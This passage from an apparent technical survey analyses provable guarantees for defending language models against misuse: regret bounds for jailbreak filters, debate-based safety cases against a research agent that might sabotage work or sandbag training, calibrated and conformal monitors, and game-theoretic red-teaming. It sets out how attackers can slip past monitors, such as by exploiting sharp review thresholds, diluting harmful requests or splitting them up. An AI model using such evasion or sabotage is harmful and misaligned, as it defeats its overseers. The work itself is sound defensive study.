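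The result also covers attackers whose memory fades gradually, but people who attack AI systems can save every successful prompt. A developer can make saved prompts less useful by retraining the model or replacing the filters, so bounded memory may be a fair assumption for attacks that depend on details of the current defence, though it is a poor one for attacks that work on most defences.

### Low and high stakes

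A regret bound adds up losses, so it allows many small failures. For insults or copyrighted lyrics, 387 extra breaches in 100,000 attacks might be acceptable, but one complete set of instructions for a nerve agent could do more harm than all 387 combined.

*Low stakes alignment* (Christiano, 2021) calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions. Let ρ be the most that a single decision can change the total value, and let *k* be the number of decisions made before the developer can retrain the system on its mistakes. Over *T* decisions, the goal is to stay within order $\rho k\sqrt{T}$ of the total value a well-aligned system would achieve. If ρ is $1,000, *k* is 10 and *T* is 10,000, this comes to $1 million, ignoring constants, which is small if the decisions together are worth $100 million. If a single decision could lose the whole $100 million, the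 bound is $100 billion, which is useless because it exceeds the total at stake.

Ordinary gradient-based training has a proven bound of this kind only when the loss is convex, which it isn't for neural networks. Christiano offers a heuristic argument that neural networks will behave similarly.

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, apply the idea to an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. A safety case sets out the reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In this one, developers train the agent through debates in which one AI system looks for flaws in another's answers and a judge decides who is right. They continue the training while the agent is in use. If training still leaves an error rate of ε′, the regret is of order

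$$\rho k\sqrt{T}+\rho\,\epsilon' T.$$

The second term grows in proportion to *T*, so the errors never become negligible. Buhl and colleagues therefore argue that the setting can tolerate them. The agent works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and produces a research paper. The developers check the paper with repeated debates and then reset the data centre. Sabotage would require at least *Z* bad actions within one run. Suppose the agent takes 2,000 actions with an error rate of 0.1%, and *Z* is 20. The expected number of bad actions is two, so by Markov's inequality the chance of 20 or more is at most 10%. This bound holds even if the agent chooses when to make its errors, as long as the expected number stays at two.

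The argument fails if one bad action is enough to cause disaster, because a low error rate doesn't rule out that action and retraining afterward comes too late. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge this. They also say the argument isn't strong with current techniques even when the stakes are low, partly because nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a model isn't deliberately underperforming during training.

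### Asking for help before a mistake

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) replaces the sum of losses with a product of payoffs, where each payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round. The product is the chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether. The ordinary requirement is only that average regret falls towards zero, for example as $1/\sqrt{T}$. Over 10,000 rounds, that could mean a 1% risk of catastrophe in every round, which makes catastrophe virtually certain. The paper therefore requires total regret to go to zero as *T* grows.

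A learner can't achieve this by trial and error, since any untried action might be disastrous. In their model, it can ask a mentor, such as a human supervisor, what to do. They prove that, in the worst case, a learner that asks in a shrinking share of rounds becomes almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would.

Two further assumptions make the problem solvable. The mentor's policy must belong to a known family with finite Littlestone dimension, the measure that also determines whether a random sample can represent an attacker's stream. The mentor's action for one input must also be nearly as safe for any input close to it. The algorithm picks each action by running a version of multiplicative weights over possible policies. If the input is too far from every earlier input for which the mentor chose that action, the algorithm asks for help instead. Multiplicative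 weights limits the number of mistakes, and the distance rule limits how dangerous each can be. The inputs may come from an attacker who adapts to everything the learner has done.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) improves the rates and extends the result to settings where actions permanently affect later rewards. It compares the learner with a mentor who starts in the same state and follows a separate path, so the learner's regret includes rewards lost because of an earlier mistake, even if it acts as well as possible afterward. In this respect the measure resembles policy regret.

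The number of questions grows as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, where *n* is the number of dimensions needed to describe an input. Ignoring constants, a learner facing a million inputs would ask questions on about 3% of them with one dimension, 53% with ten and 93% with a hundred. Language models commonly represent text with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so the supervisor might have to review nearly everything.

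Attackers are also likely to target the closeness assumption. A jailbreak often looks like a harmless request, and if the distance measure places the two close together, the learner will proceed without asking. The guarantee is more useful for a narrow task, such as approving payments of a few standard types, where the developer can say which differences between inputs matter.

### Breaches that nobody notices

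Multiplicative weights requires the developer to know which filters each attack would have got past. A developer who learns only what happened with the filter in use can run EXP3, but its regret bound for 20 filters and 100,000 attacks is about 6,480, compared with 387 for multiplicative weights. Often the developer doesn't even learn whether an attack got past the filter in use, because the attacker leaves once they have the answer.

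A developer who can't check every round can still bound regret by checking some at random. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues prove that if the developer decides at random, independently for each round, whether to check it, and learns only from these checks, the regret is at most (*T*/*k*) *R*(*k*), where *k* is the expected number of checks in *T* rounds and *R*(*k*) is the bound for *k* fully observed rounds. Checking 5% of the 100,000 attacks raises the limit from 387 to about 1,730, and checking 1% raises it to 3,870. The attacker must not know in advance which prompts the reviewers will check.

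But the reviewers don't have a list of attacks to sample from. If one prompt in a thousand is an attack, they have to read about 5 million prompts to check 5,000 attacks.

Checking prompts before the system answers gives a better guarantee than checking them afterwards. Plaut, Zhu and Russell adapt a result by Russo and colleagues for a learner that sees the correct action before it has to act in a random fraction *p* of rounds. Its regret is at most $2\ln N/p^2$. With 20 filters and *p* = 5%, that limits extra breaches to about 2,400, however long the system runs. If reviewers check the same share only afterwards, the limit for 10 million attacks is about 17,300.

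All of these bounds assume that reviewers can recognise a breach. Suppose 40,000 of 100,000 attacks would get past filter A, but reviewers would recognise only a tenth of these breaches. Filter B would allow 10,000, all of them obvious. The developer's records would show 4,000 breaches for A and 10,000 for B, so the algorithm would favour A and allow up to four times as many breaches as B would. The recorded regret would be small, but the true regret would be close to 30,000. An attacker can cause this deliberately by splitting a dangerous request into questions that look innocent individually. More frequent checks don't help with that, but reviewing whole conversations might.

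### Swap regret

External regret can also hide a pattern in the defender's own choices. Suppose a developer used filter A on 50 attacks and filter B on another 50, and never used filter C. The table shows how many attacks each filter would have let through.

| Filter | Attacks on which the developer used A | Attacks on which the developer used B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 50 | 70 |
| B | 50 | 20 | 70 |
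| C | 0 | 40 | 40 |

The developer had 20 + 20 = 40 breaches, the same as the best single filter, so the external regret is zero. But replacing every use of A with C, and keeping B elsewhere, would have left only 20 breaches.

Swap regret measures this kind of missed improvement. It is the defender's loss minus the loss under the best rule φ that replaces each choice, wherever the defender made it, with some other choice or leaves it unchanged:

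$$\max_{\varphi}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(X_t)-\ell_t(\varphi(X_t))\Big].$$

Here $\ell_t(x)$ is the loss of choice *x* in round *t*. Swap regret is never smaller than external regret, because φ can replace every choice with the same one. In the example, swap regret is 20. An attacker who notices when the developer tends to use A can keep exploiting that habit without causing any external regret.

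Blum and Mansour showed how to turn an algorithm with low external regret into one with low swap regret. Their method runs a separate copy of the algorithm for each filter, and each copy learns what the developer should have used in place of that filter. With 20 copies, each with regret at most 387, the swap regret is at most 7,740. Swap regret still treats the attacks as fixed, so the silent and explaining filters cause the same problem as before. Arora, Dekel and Tewari define a version of regret that includes the attacker's reactions, and show that batching limits this regret against attackers with bounded memory.

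## What calibration promises when the attacker sees the forecast

Many monitors report a probability, and the developer decides what to do with it. Suppose a monitor reads the opening of each conversation and forecasts how likely the user is to make a harmful request later. The forecasts are calibrated if about 30% of the conversations given a 30% forecast later include a harmful request, and likewise for every other value the monitor uses.

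Over *T* conversations, let *n*(*p*) be the number with forecast *p*, and *m*(*p*) the number of those that were harmful. Dai and Fishelson (2026), in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$*, define the calibration error as

$$\sum_p \big|\,m(p)-p\,n(p)\,\big|.$$

| Conversation | Forecast | Harmful? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | No |
| 2 | 80% | Yes |
| 3 | 20% | Yes |
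| 4 | 50% | No |
| 5 | 20% | No |
| 6 | 80% | Yes |
| 7 | 20% | Yes |
| 8 | 50% | Yes |
| 9 | 80% | Yes |
| 10 | 20% | No |

Five conversations had a forecast of 20%, so perfect calibration would require one to be harmful. Two were, which adds 1 to the error. One of the two conversations forecast at 50% was harmful, which adds nothing. All three conversations forecast at 80% were harmful, compared with an expected 2.4, which adds 0.6. The total calibration error is 1.6, or 0.16 per conversation.

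### Hidden and revealed forecasts

In 1985, Oakes and Dawid showed that no deterministic forecaster is calibrated against every opponent. *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (Foster and Hart, 2018) describes an opponent who makes the event happen exactly when the forecast is below 50%. An attacker with a copy of the monitor can do this by making a harmful request whenever the forecast is below 50% and chatting harmlessly otherwise. Every conversation forecast at 30% then turns out harmful, an error of 0.7, and every conversation forecast at 60% turns out harmless, an error of 0.6. These errors never cancel, because the same forecast always leads to the same outcome. Over *T* conversations, the total calibration error is at least *T*/2, whatever the monitor does.

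Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that a randomised forecaster can be calibrated against every opponent. The opponent may know the algorithm and see all past forecasts, but has to act without seeing the current one.

*Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2021) explains such methods as a form of hedging. For example, suppose the conversations forecast at 40% have so far included 6 more harmful ones than predicted, and those forecast at 50% have included 3 fewer. The monitor now picks 40% with probability 1/3 and 50% with probability 2/3. A harmful conversation would increase the error if the monitor picked 40% and reduce it if the monitor picked 50%, and a harmless one would do the reverse. With these odds, the sum of the squared errors rises by 0.69 on average if the next conversation is harmful and by 0.62 if it is harmless, so the attacker gains little from either choice. If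 the sum of squares rises by less than 1 per conversation, the errors grow only with the square root of the number of conversations.

An attacker who sees the draw can make a harmful request after a forecast of 40% and behave well after a forecast of 50%. The average increase is then 4.7 instead of 0.7, and it grows with the errors. Randomness therefore doesn't help a forecaster whose opponent sees each forecast before acting. Foster and Hart call such forecasts leaky. A developer can leak a forecast without publishing it, for example by asking for identification only when the forecast is high.

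Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, gives a different proof of Foster and Vohra's result, using the minimax theorem for two-player games. A forecaster who knew the opponent's strategy could work out the true probability each time and announce it, so there is a good reply to each opponent. As the example of the two filters showed, this doesn't usually mean that one reply works against every opponent. But when both sides can randomise and neither sees the other's current move, the minimax theorem guarantees a single forecasting strategy that works against all of them.

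### How quickly the error shrinks

Hart also shows that *N*³ rounds are enough for an expected error of at most 1/*N* per round. So 1,000 conversations are enough for an error of 10%, and a million are enough for 1%. The total error over *T* conversations is at most about $T^{2/3}$.

*Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) explains where this exponent comes from. Suppose a forecaster knows the true probability for each of a million conversations and rounds it to one of 100 values: 0.5%, 1.5% and so on up to 99.5%. Rounding moves each forecast by at most half a percentage point, for a total error of at most 5,000. If the forecaster uses each value 10,000 times, chance typically moves the number of harmful conversations at each value by up to 50 from its expectation, which adds up to another 5,000 across the 100 values. Using more values would reduce the rounding error but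 increase the error from chance. The two errors are equal when the number of values is the cube root of *T*.

A forecaster can lower the exponent in the error bound slightly below 2/3 by choosing forecasts that make past errors cancel. Dagan and colleagues proved this in 2025 but didn't specify the size of the improvement. In July 2026, *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound* gave such a forecaster that runs in a reasonable time. That October, Dai and Fishelson proved a bound of order $T^{0.662942288}$, the first with an explicit exponent below 2/3. The best possible exponent is still unknown, though Dagan and colleagues had also shown that no forecaster can guarantee an error below the order of $T^{0.54389}$.

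Dai and Fishelson's proof uses a game on a row of cells. One player points to an empty cell. The other may remove minus signs to its left and plus signs to its right, then must put a plus or a minus in the cell. Each cell stands for a narrow range of probabilities, and each remaining sign stands for a forecasting error that may still be uncancelled. A strategy that leaves few signs can therefore be turned into a forecaster with a small calibration error.

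The new exponent makes no practical difference. Even if the constants were equal, the bound for a million conversations would fall only from 10,000 to about 9,500, and *T* would have to reach about 10^81 for the new bound to be half the old one. The constants are also far from equal, because the bound on the number of remaining signs includes a factor of about 2 × 10^20. That factor makes the calibration bound larger than *T* itself until *T* reaches about 10^60, and larger than Hart's bound until *T* has more than 5,000 digits. Dai and Fishelson chose their constants to make the proof work, and a more careful analysis might shrink them. For now, Hart's bound is more useful to a certifier who needs a number.

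A developer may also want the forecasts to be calibrated within categories, such as chemistry and coding. If there are only a few categories and membership depends only on the conversation, it is enough to run a separate forecaster for each combination of categories. If membership can also depend on the forecast, *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* proves that no method can guarantee a calibration error of lower order than $T^{2/3}$, even with three categories.

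### Smooth calibration

Ordinary calibration treats 29.99% and 30.01% as unrelated forecasts. In an example from Foster and Hart, it rains on 10 of the 200 days with a forecast of 30.01% and on 80 of the 100 days with a forecast of 29.99%. The calibration error averages about a third per day, yet every forecast is close to 30% and it rains on exactly 30% of the 300 days.

Smooth calibration compares forecasts with outcomes across nearby forecasts. When checking 30%, for example, it gives full weight to days with a forecast of exactly 30% and gradually less weight to days with forecasts further away. Foster and Hart prove that a deterministic forecaster can keep the smooth calibration error per round below any chosen level against every opponent, once enough rounds have passed. The number of rounds needed depends on that level and on how steeply the weights fall. Revealing a deterministic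 forecast tells the opponent nothing new, because the opponent can calculate it in advance.

The attacker who acts whenever the forecast is below 50% shows how this is possible. If the monitor alternates between 49.99% and 50.01%, the attacker alternates between harmful and harmless conversations. Half the conversations are then harmful, and every forecast is close to 50%.

*An Elementary Predictor Obtaining $2\sqrt{T}+1$ Distance to Calibration* (2024) gives a simple algorithm that handles every attacker. Its bound is on the distance to calibration, the smallest total change that would make the forecasts perfectly calibrated. The forecaster uses a grid of values, 0, 1/*m*, 2/*m* and so on up to 1, and keeps a second, imaginary list of forecasts alongside the real one. For each conversation, it does the following:

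1. Find two neighbouring grid values where the imaginary list has had too many harmful conversations (or exactly enough) at the lower value, and too few (or exactly enough) at the upper value. Such a pair always exists, because a forecast of 0 can't have too few and a forecast of 1 can't have too many.
2. Announce either of the two values.
3. After the conversation, add the upper value to the imaginary list if the conversation was harmful, and the lower value if it was harmless.

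A harmful conversation thus goes where there were too few, and a harmless one where there were too many. Each addition moves an error towards zero, or past it by at most 1, so the imaginary list's error at each grid value never exceeds 1. Its total calibration error is at most *m* + 1. The real forecasts differ from the imaginary ones by at most 1/*m* each, or *T*/*m* in total. With *m* = √*T*, the distance to calibration is at most

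$$\frac{T}{m}+m+1=2\sqrt{T}+1.$$

The argument covers every sequence of outcomes, so it holds whatever the attacker knows. If the developer doesn't know *T*, the forecaster can restart with a longer horizon each time the current one ends, as in *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024).

| Measure | Does the attacker see the forecast first? | Guarantee | For a million conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
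| Calibration error | No | At most about $T^{2/3}$ on average | 10,000 |
| Calibration error | Yes | None below *T*/2 | 500,000 |
| Distance to calibration | Yes | At most $2\sqrt{T}+1$ | 2,001 |

No forecaster can guarantee a smooth calibration error below the order of √*T*. This was unclear until November 2026 because the obvious opponent, who flips a fair coin each time, doesn't force an error that large. *On the Distance from Calibration in Sequential Prediction* (2024) shows that a forecaster facing coin flips can correct past errors with slightly biased forecasts and keep the distance from calibration to the order of $(\log T)^{3/2}$.

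Ji and Gu (2026), in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration*, construct an opponent against whom these corrections add to the calibration error. When there have been more harmful conversations than forecast, the opponent makes the next one more likely to be harmful. To cancel the surplus, the forecaster has to overestimate a probability that is already above one half, and smooth calibration penalises this pattern. If the surplus or shortfall reaches √*T*/3, the opponent repeats the same outcome until the end so that the gap can't shrink. The expected smooth calibration error is at least (9/155)√*T*, or about 58 for a million conversations. The same lower bound holds for some oblivious attacker, who fixes every outcome in advance, so hiding the forecasts would not avoid it.

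### Calibrated forecasts that separate nothing

If one conversation in ten is harmful, a monitor that always forecasts 10% is perfectly calibrated. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) calls this kind of solution "trivial and unenlightening". Suppose 100 of 1,000 conversations are harmful and reviewers can read 180. With the constant forecast, they have to choose at random and will find about 18 harmful ones. Another monitor forecasts 50% for 180 conversations, 90 of them harmful, and about 1.2% for the other 820, 10 of them harmful. It is also perfectly calibrated, but reviewers who read the 180 conversations with the higher forecast will find 90 harmful ones.

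An attacker can also hide harmful requests while the forecasts stay calibrated. Suppose the monitor forecasts a 0.1% chance of a harmful request for conversations that open with a school chemistry question, and the developer reviews only conversations with forecasts above 1%. The attacker opens a thousand such conversations and makes a harmful request in one of them. The forecast matches the actual rate exactly, and nobody reviews the request. The attacker can repeat this indefinitely by holding 999 harmless conversations for each harmful one.

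When harm is rare, the guarantees don't rule out a monitor that always forecasts zero. If 1,000 of a million conversations are harmful, this monitor has a calibration error of 1,000, well within the 10,000 that Hart's bound allows. Its distance to calibration is also below the 2,001 allowed by the bound on that distance. At the same rate of harm, guaranteeing an error of at most a tenth of the number of harmful conversations would take 10^12 conversations under Hart's bound and about 400 million under the bound on the distance to calibration. At a million conversations a day, that is around 2,700 years and 400 days respectively.

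### Coverage on any sequence

Some monitors report a set of possible labels, such as "safe" and "cybercrime", instead of a probability. Split conformal calibration picks the threshold for these sets once, using examples that must be exchangeable with later cases. Adaptive conformal inference (ACI), which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, adjusts the threshold after every prompt and assumes nothing about where the prompts come from.

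Ramalingam, Kiyani and Roth (2025), in *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction*, analyse a version in which each label has a score between 0 and 1 that measures how badly it fits the prompt. The prediction set contains every label with a score no higher than the threshold θ. For a target coverage *q* and a step size η, the rule is

$$\theta\leftarrow\begin{cases}\theta+\eta q & \text{if the set missed the true label,}\\ \theta-\eta(1-q) & \text{if the set contained it.}\end{cases}$$

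With *q* = 90% and η = 0.05, a miss raises the threshold by 0.045 and a success lowers it by 0.005, so nine successes offset one miss. If the threshold starts at 0, it equals η*T*(*q* − coverage) after *T* prompts. It also can't move far outside the range from 0 to 1. A threshold of 1 or more puts every label in the set, so the next step is downward, and a negative threshold leaves the set empty, so the next step is upward. It follows that

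$$|\text{coverage}-q|\;\le\;\frac{1+\eta}{\eta T}.$$

Over 10,000 prompts, coverage is within 0.21 percentage points of the target. This holds for every sequence of prompts, even if an attacker sees the current threshold before choosing each one.

The attacker can choose which prompts the monitor misses, but can't change the number of misses by much. Nine easy, harmless prompts lower the threshold by 0.045. The attacker then sends a harmful prompt whose true label scores just above the threshold, and repeats the cycle. The monitor misses every harmful prompt, even though coverage is still the guaranteed 90%.

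A monitor can also meet the target without being informative. Yang, Kim and Park (2026) point out in *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-Bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* that a "lazy learner" that always returns the full set of labels never misses. A monitor could hit exactly 90% by returning every label for nine out of ten prompts and none for the tenth. Liu, Dobriban and Orabona (2026) note in *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* that methods based on ACI can also output useless sets, either infinite or empty.

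### When low regret implies coverage

ACI is a form of gradient descent, a standard method with low regret, applied to the pinball loss. If *s* is the true label's score and *θ* is the threshold, the loss is *q*(*s* − *θ*) when the threshold is too low and (1 − *q*)(*θ* − *s*) when it is too high. With a 90% target, *q* is 0.9, so a threshold that is too low gives nine times the loss of one that is too high by the same amount. If the scores come independently from one distribution, the threshold that minimises the average loss gives the target coverage.

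Ramalingam and colleagues show that low regret doesn't explain why the method works. In their example, the target coverage is 50%, the true label's score alternates between 0.5 and 1, and the threshold alternates between 0.4 and 0.9. The threshold is always 0.1 too low, so the loss is 0.05 per round. The best fixed threshold has a higher average loss, 0.125, so the algorithm has no regret even though its coverage is zero.

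Low regret provably implies coverage if the scores are independent draws from a reasonably smooth distribution and the algorithm sets its threshold without looking at the current prompt, as ACI does. The prediction set still depends on the prompt through the labels' scores. If the threshold may also depend on the prompt, low regret doesn't guarantee coverage even for independent draws, because the prompt can link the threshold to the score. The positive result doesn't apply to an attacker who picks prompts in response to the monitor, because the resulting scores aren't independent draws.

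Swap regret gives a better guarantee. In the example, replacing every 0.4 with 0.5 and every 0.9 with 1 would have removed the whole loss, so the swap regret is large. Ramalingam and colleagues prove that, if the scores are spread out enough, low swap regret is equivalent to approximately correct coverage at each threshold value separately. The result needs no assumption about the attacker. Low swap regret also rules out monitors that reach 90% coverage by mixing thresholds that almost always succeed with ones that almost always fail.

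Liu and colleagues find another kind of regret that is sufficient. Linearised regret replaces each difference in loss with the slope of the loss times the difference in threshold:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t\,(\theta_t-u),$$

where *u* is the fixed threshold used for comparison. The slope $g_t$ is 1 − *q* after a success and −*q* after a miss, so the slopes add up to *T* times the gap between actual and target coverage. If that gap stayed at five percentage points, the sum of the slopes would be 0.05*T* in size. Moving *u* far enough in the right direction would then make the linearised regret grow in proportion to *T*. An algorithm that keeps it small for every *u* must therefore have nearly the right coverage.

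These methods usually receive the true label after every prompt. Yang and colleagues study a setting where the attacker adapts to past rounds and the label is revealed only if the prediction set contained it. Their algorithm is a version of EXP3 whose loss includes a small penalty for large sets. They prove that its miss rate exceeds the target by at most the regret per round plus a term that shrinks to zero.

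### A monitor tested on rewritten prompts

*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, August 2026) tested a monitor that gets even less feedback. For each prompt, the monitor either outputs a prediction set or requests the label from a reviewer, and it is never told whether a set was right. It requests labels for a random fraction $T^{-1/3}$ of prompts and uses them to estimate how well each candidate threshold is doing.

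The researchers trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to sort prompts into "safe" and 13 risk categories. They trained it only on ordinary prompts from WildGuardMix, a public data set that also contains adversarial rewrites. The model's single best guess was right for 78.5% of 8,584 ordinary prompts but only 59.1% of 6,404 rewritten ones.

A parameter β controls how much the method favours coverage over small sets. With β = 0.75 and 64 candidate thresholds, coverage on the rewritten prompts was 72.1%, and the sets averaged three of the 14 labels. With eight thresholds, coverage was 77.6%, but the sets averaged 5.75 labels. ACI, which received the label after every prompt, produced slightly smaller sets at similar coverage.

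The theorem promises much less than this. For |*M*| candidate thresholds, expected coverage is at least

$$\beta-\frac{2\sqrt{\ln|M|}+1}{T^{1/3}}.$$

For the run with 64 thresholds, this is about 48%. Even with β = 1, which removes any reward for small sets, a 90% guarantee would require about 131,000 prompts.

Skalse and colleagues count a question to the reviewer as a coverage failure. Such questions made up about 5 of the 28 percentage points of failure, and the other 23 were prompts whose true label was missing from the set. If a fifth of the prompts in a service were harmful, a monitor with these figures could miss nearly all of them. The guarantee also covers only oblivious attackers, though they may know the classifier and the algorithm. The experiment matches this assumption because the rewrites came from an existing data set and nobody adapted them to the monitor. It is good evidence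 that the method handles unfamiliar wording, but it didn't test an attacker who responds to the monitor's decisions.

### Acting on calibrated scores

A developer can use calibrated forecasts to predict totals and choose responses. If 10,000 conversations each have a forecast of 2%, about 200 of them will be harmful, apart from the calibration error. If a review costs $1 and an unreviewed harmful request costs $100, reviewing saves money on average whenever the forecast is above 1%. A developer who follows this rule has low swap regret, because no other way of responding to the same forecasts would have cost less on the same conversations.

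Once the attacker sees the forecasts, the monitor can guarantee only smooth calibration, and a sharp cut-off becomes dangerous. Suppose the attacker causes harm only when the forecast is below 50%, the monitor alternates between 49.99% and 50.01%, and the developer reviews every conversation with a forecast of 50% or more. The reviewers then read all the harmless conversations and none of the harmful ones, even though the smooth calibration error is close to zero.

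A gradual response avoids this. Let *f*(*p*) be the probability that a reviewer reads a conversation with forecast *p*, and suppose *f* rises by at most *L* times any increase in the forecast, where *L* is at least 1. By Ji and Gu's definition of smooth calibration error, the sum of *f*(*p*)·*p* over all conversations predicts the expected number of harmful conversations that reviewers read, to within *L* times that error. The smooth calibration error is at most twice the distance to calibration, so the deterministic forecaster keeps the smooth calibration error below about 4,000 for a million conversations. If *f*(*p*) = *p*, then *L* = 1 and the prediction is off by at most about 4,000. If *f* rises steadily from 0 to 1 between forecasts of 45% and 55%, then *L* = 10 and the limit is about 40,000. A sharp cut-off has no finite *L*, so this argument gives no limit. These limits also require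 that the attacker can't predict which conversations the reviewers will read.

With *f*(*p*) = *p*, reviewers read about half of the harmful conversations in the alternating example. The attacker could do better by aiming for low forecasts, where reviews are rare, but a calibrated monitor would have to raise those forecasts if many of the conversations turned out harmful.

The developer can't tell from calibration what would happen under a different review policy. Foster and Hart show that if the opponent reacts to each forecast by a fixed, continuous rule, smoothly calibrated forecasts must settle near values that the reaction makes true. Suppose the share of conversations that are harmful each day is 8% minus 0.6 times that day's forecast, because attackers hold back when the forecast is high. The forecasts then settle at 5%, and 5% of conversations are harmful. If the developer doubled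 the number of reviews at every forecast, attackers might hold back more or change their methods, and the developer couldn't tell which from the record of accurate 5% forecasts.

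## Equilibrium and commitment against a strategic attacker

A developer often can't learn from past data how attackers would react to a new policy. The developer can instead use game theory to work out the best response of an attacker who knows the policy, and then choose the policy that does best against that response.

### Mixing two filters

A developer can again run only one of two filters on each prompt, but now neither filter is perfect. The table gives the chance that each filter blocks each kind of attack.

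| | Request in code | Request in role-play |
|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Filter B | 0.2 | 0.8 |

This is a zero-sum game, meaning that one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. If the developer always uses filter A, the attacker will choose role-play and the filter will block 30% of attacks. Filter B alone guarantees only 20%. If the developer instead flips a fair coin to choose the filter for each prompt, the chance of blocking a request in code is (0.9 + 0.2)/2 = 0.55, and the chance of blocking one in role-play is (0.3 + 0.8)/2 = 0.55. The developer then blocks 55% of attacks on average, whatever the attacker does. Game theorists call a random choice with fixed probabilities a mixed strategy.

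No other mix guarantees more. An attacker who uses code 5/12 of the time and role-play 7/12 of the time faces a 55% chance of being blocked by either filter. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 states that the two sides' guarantees meet in this way in every zero-sum game with finitely many options. If $M_{ij}$ is the chance that filter *i* blocks attack *j*, then

$$\max_p\,\min_j\,\sum_i p_i M_{ij}\;=\;\min_q\,\max_i\,\sum_j q_j M_{ij}.$$

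On the left, the developer commits to probabilities *p* and the attacker responds. On the right, the attacker commits to probabilities *q* and the developer responds. The common result, 0.55 here, is the value of the game.

The developer can therefore publish the odds without losing anything, as Kerckhoffs's principle requires, but must hide the result of each coin flip. An attacker who sees which filter is running will send role-play to filter A and code to filter B. The developer then blocks only 25% of attacks, fewer than with filter A alone.

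Mixing with hidden flips makes the best use of the developer's two weak filters, but a 55% chance of blocking each attempt is still poor protection against an attacker who can try repeatedly. If the developer flips a fresh coin each time, an attacker with five attempts gets through at least once with probability 1 − 0.55^5, or about 95%.

A developer who doesn't know the numbers in the table can still approach the value of the game by learning. Whatever mix of attacks arrives, one of the filters would block at least 55% of them on average. With two filters and 100,000 attacks, multiplicative weights has a regret of at most 186, so it blocks at least 54,814 attacks on average.

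### Committing to a policy in public

The Stackelberg value is the best payoff a player (the leader) can get by committing to a strategy that the opponent (the follower) sees and responds to. In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) let the leader commit to a mixed strategy and assume that a follower with several equally good responses picks the one the leader prefers. In a zero-sum game the Stackelberg value equals the minimax value, so it is also 0.55 in the filter example.

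Real misuse is not zero-sum. Refusing a harmless request hurts the developer without helping the attacker, while banning an attacker's account may hurt the attacker more than it helps the developer. Suppose strict review stops every attack but lowers the developer's payoff by 1 per request, mainly through delays and wrong refusals. Under light review every attack succeeds, which lowers the developer's payoff by 10 and raises the attacker's by 1. An attacker caught by strict review loses an account worth 4. The table lists the developer's payoff first.

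| | Attack | Stay away |
|---|---|---|
| Light review | −10, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Strict review | −1, −4 | −1, 0 |

If the developer gives a random share *s* of requests strict review, an attack earns (1 − *s*) − 4*s* = 1 − 5*s* on average. This is negative once *s* is slightly above 20%, so the attacker does better by not attacking. The developer's Stackelberg value is therefore −0.2.

This arrangement is unstable without a commitment, because when attackers stay away, the developer can save money by dropping strict review, and then the attackers return. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither side can gain by changing only its own. In this game's only Nash equilibrium, attackers attack 10% of the time and the developer pays 1 per request, five times as much as under the public commitment.

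The saving depends on knowing what attackers want. If a successful attack is worth 9 to the attacker instead of 1, strict review of 20% of requests deters nobody, and the developer loses 8.2 per request. If attackers can replace banned accounts for free, only strict review of every request will deter them. Under that policy, the developer loses 1 per request whatever the attackers' motives, so a certifier without good evidence about attackers' gains and losses should rely on it rather than on deterrence.

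### The claim that a defender at equilibrium is safe

A language model has too many possible prompts and replies to list in a table, so self-play trains an attacker and a defender against each other instead. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduced Self-RedTeam, in which a single model plays both roles. The model rewrites a request to make it more deceptive, then answers the rewritten version, and a judge model scores the answer. Liu and colleagues prove that if the two roles reach a Nash equilibrium, the defender responds safely to every prompt.

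In the proof, an unsafe reply earns the defender −1, a safe reply earns 0 or more, and a refusal earns 0. The attacker tries to make the reward as low as possible. The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that at equilibrium the defender replies unsafely to some prompt.
2. An attacker could send that prompt every time and hold the defender to −1. The equilibrium attacker must do at least as well, so the defender's reward is −1.
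3. The defender could refuse everything and earn 0. It would gain by switching, so this was not an equilibrium.

Step 2 works if the defender always gives the same reply to the same prompt, but language models usually sample replies at random. Suppose the best reply to one prompt is a refusal, worth 0, and the best reply to a second is a safe and helpful answer, worth 1. A defender that refuses the first prompt and answers the second unsafely half the time averages 0 on each. If the attacker sends only the first prompt, neither side can gain by changing, so this is a Nash equilibrium even though the defender would answer the second prompt unsafely half the time.

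*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Self-RedTeam guarantee holds only on average over replies. It uses a stricter concept, subgame perfect equilibrium, which requires the defender's strategy to be optimal for every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. A safe refusal is always available, so the highest-scoring reply to any prompt must be safe. An optimal defender gives only the highest-scoring replies, so every reply it gives is safe.

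This closes the gap, but the proof does not depend on the attacker. Any defender that picks the highest-scoring reply to every prompt is safe, however the developer trained it. The theorem is useful only if training against an attacker produces such a defender.

### How the premises hold up

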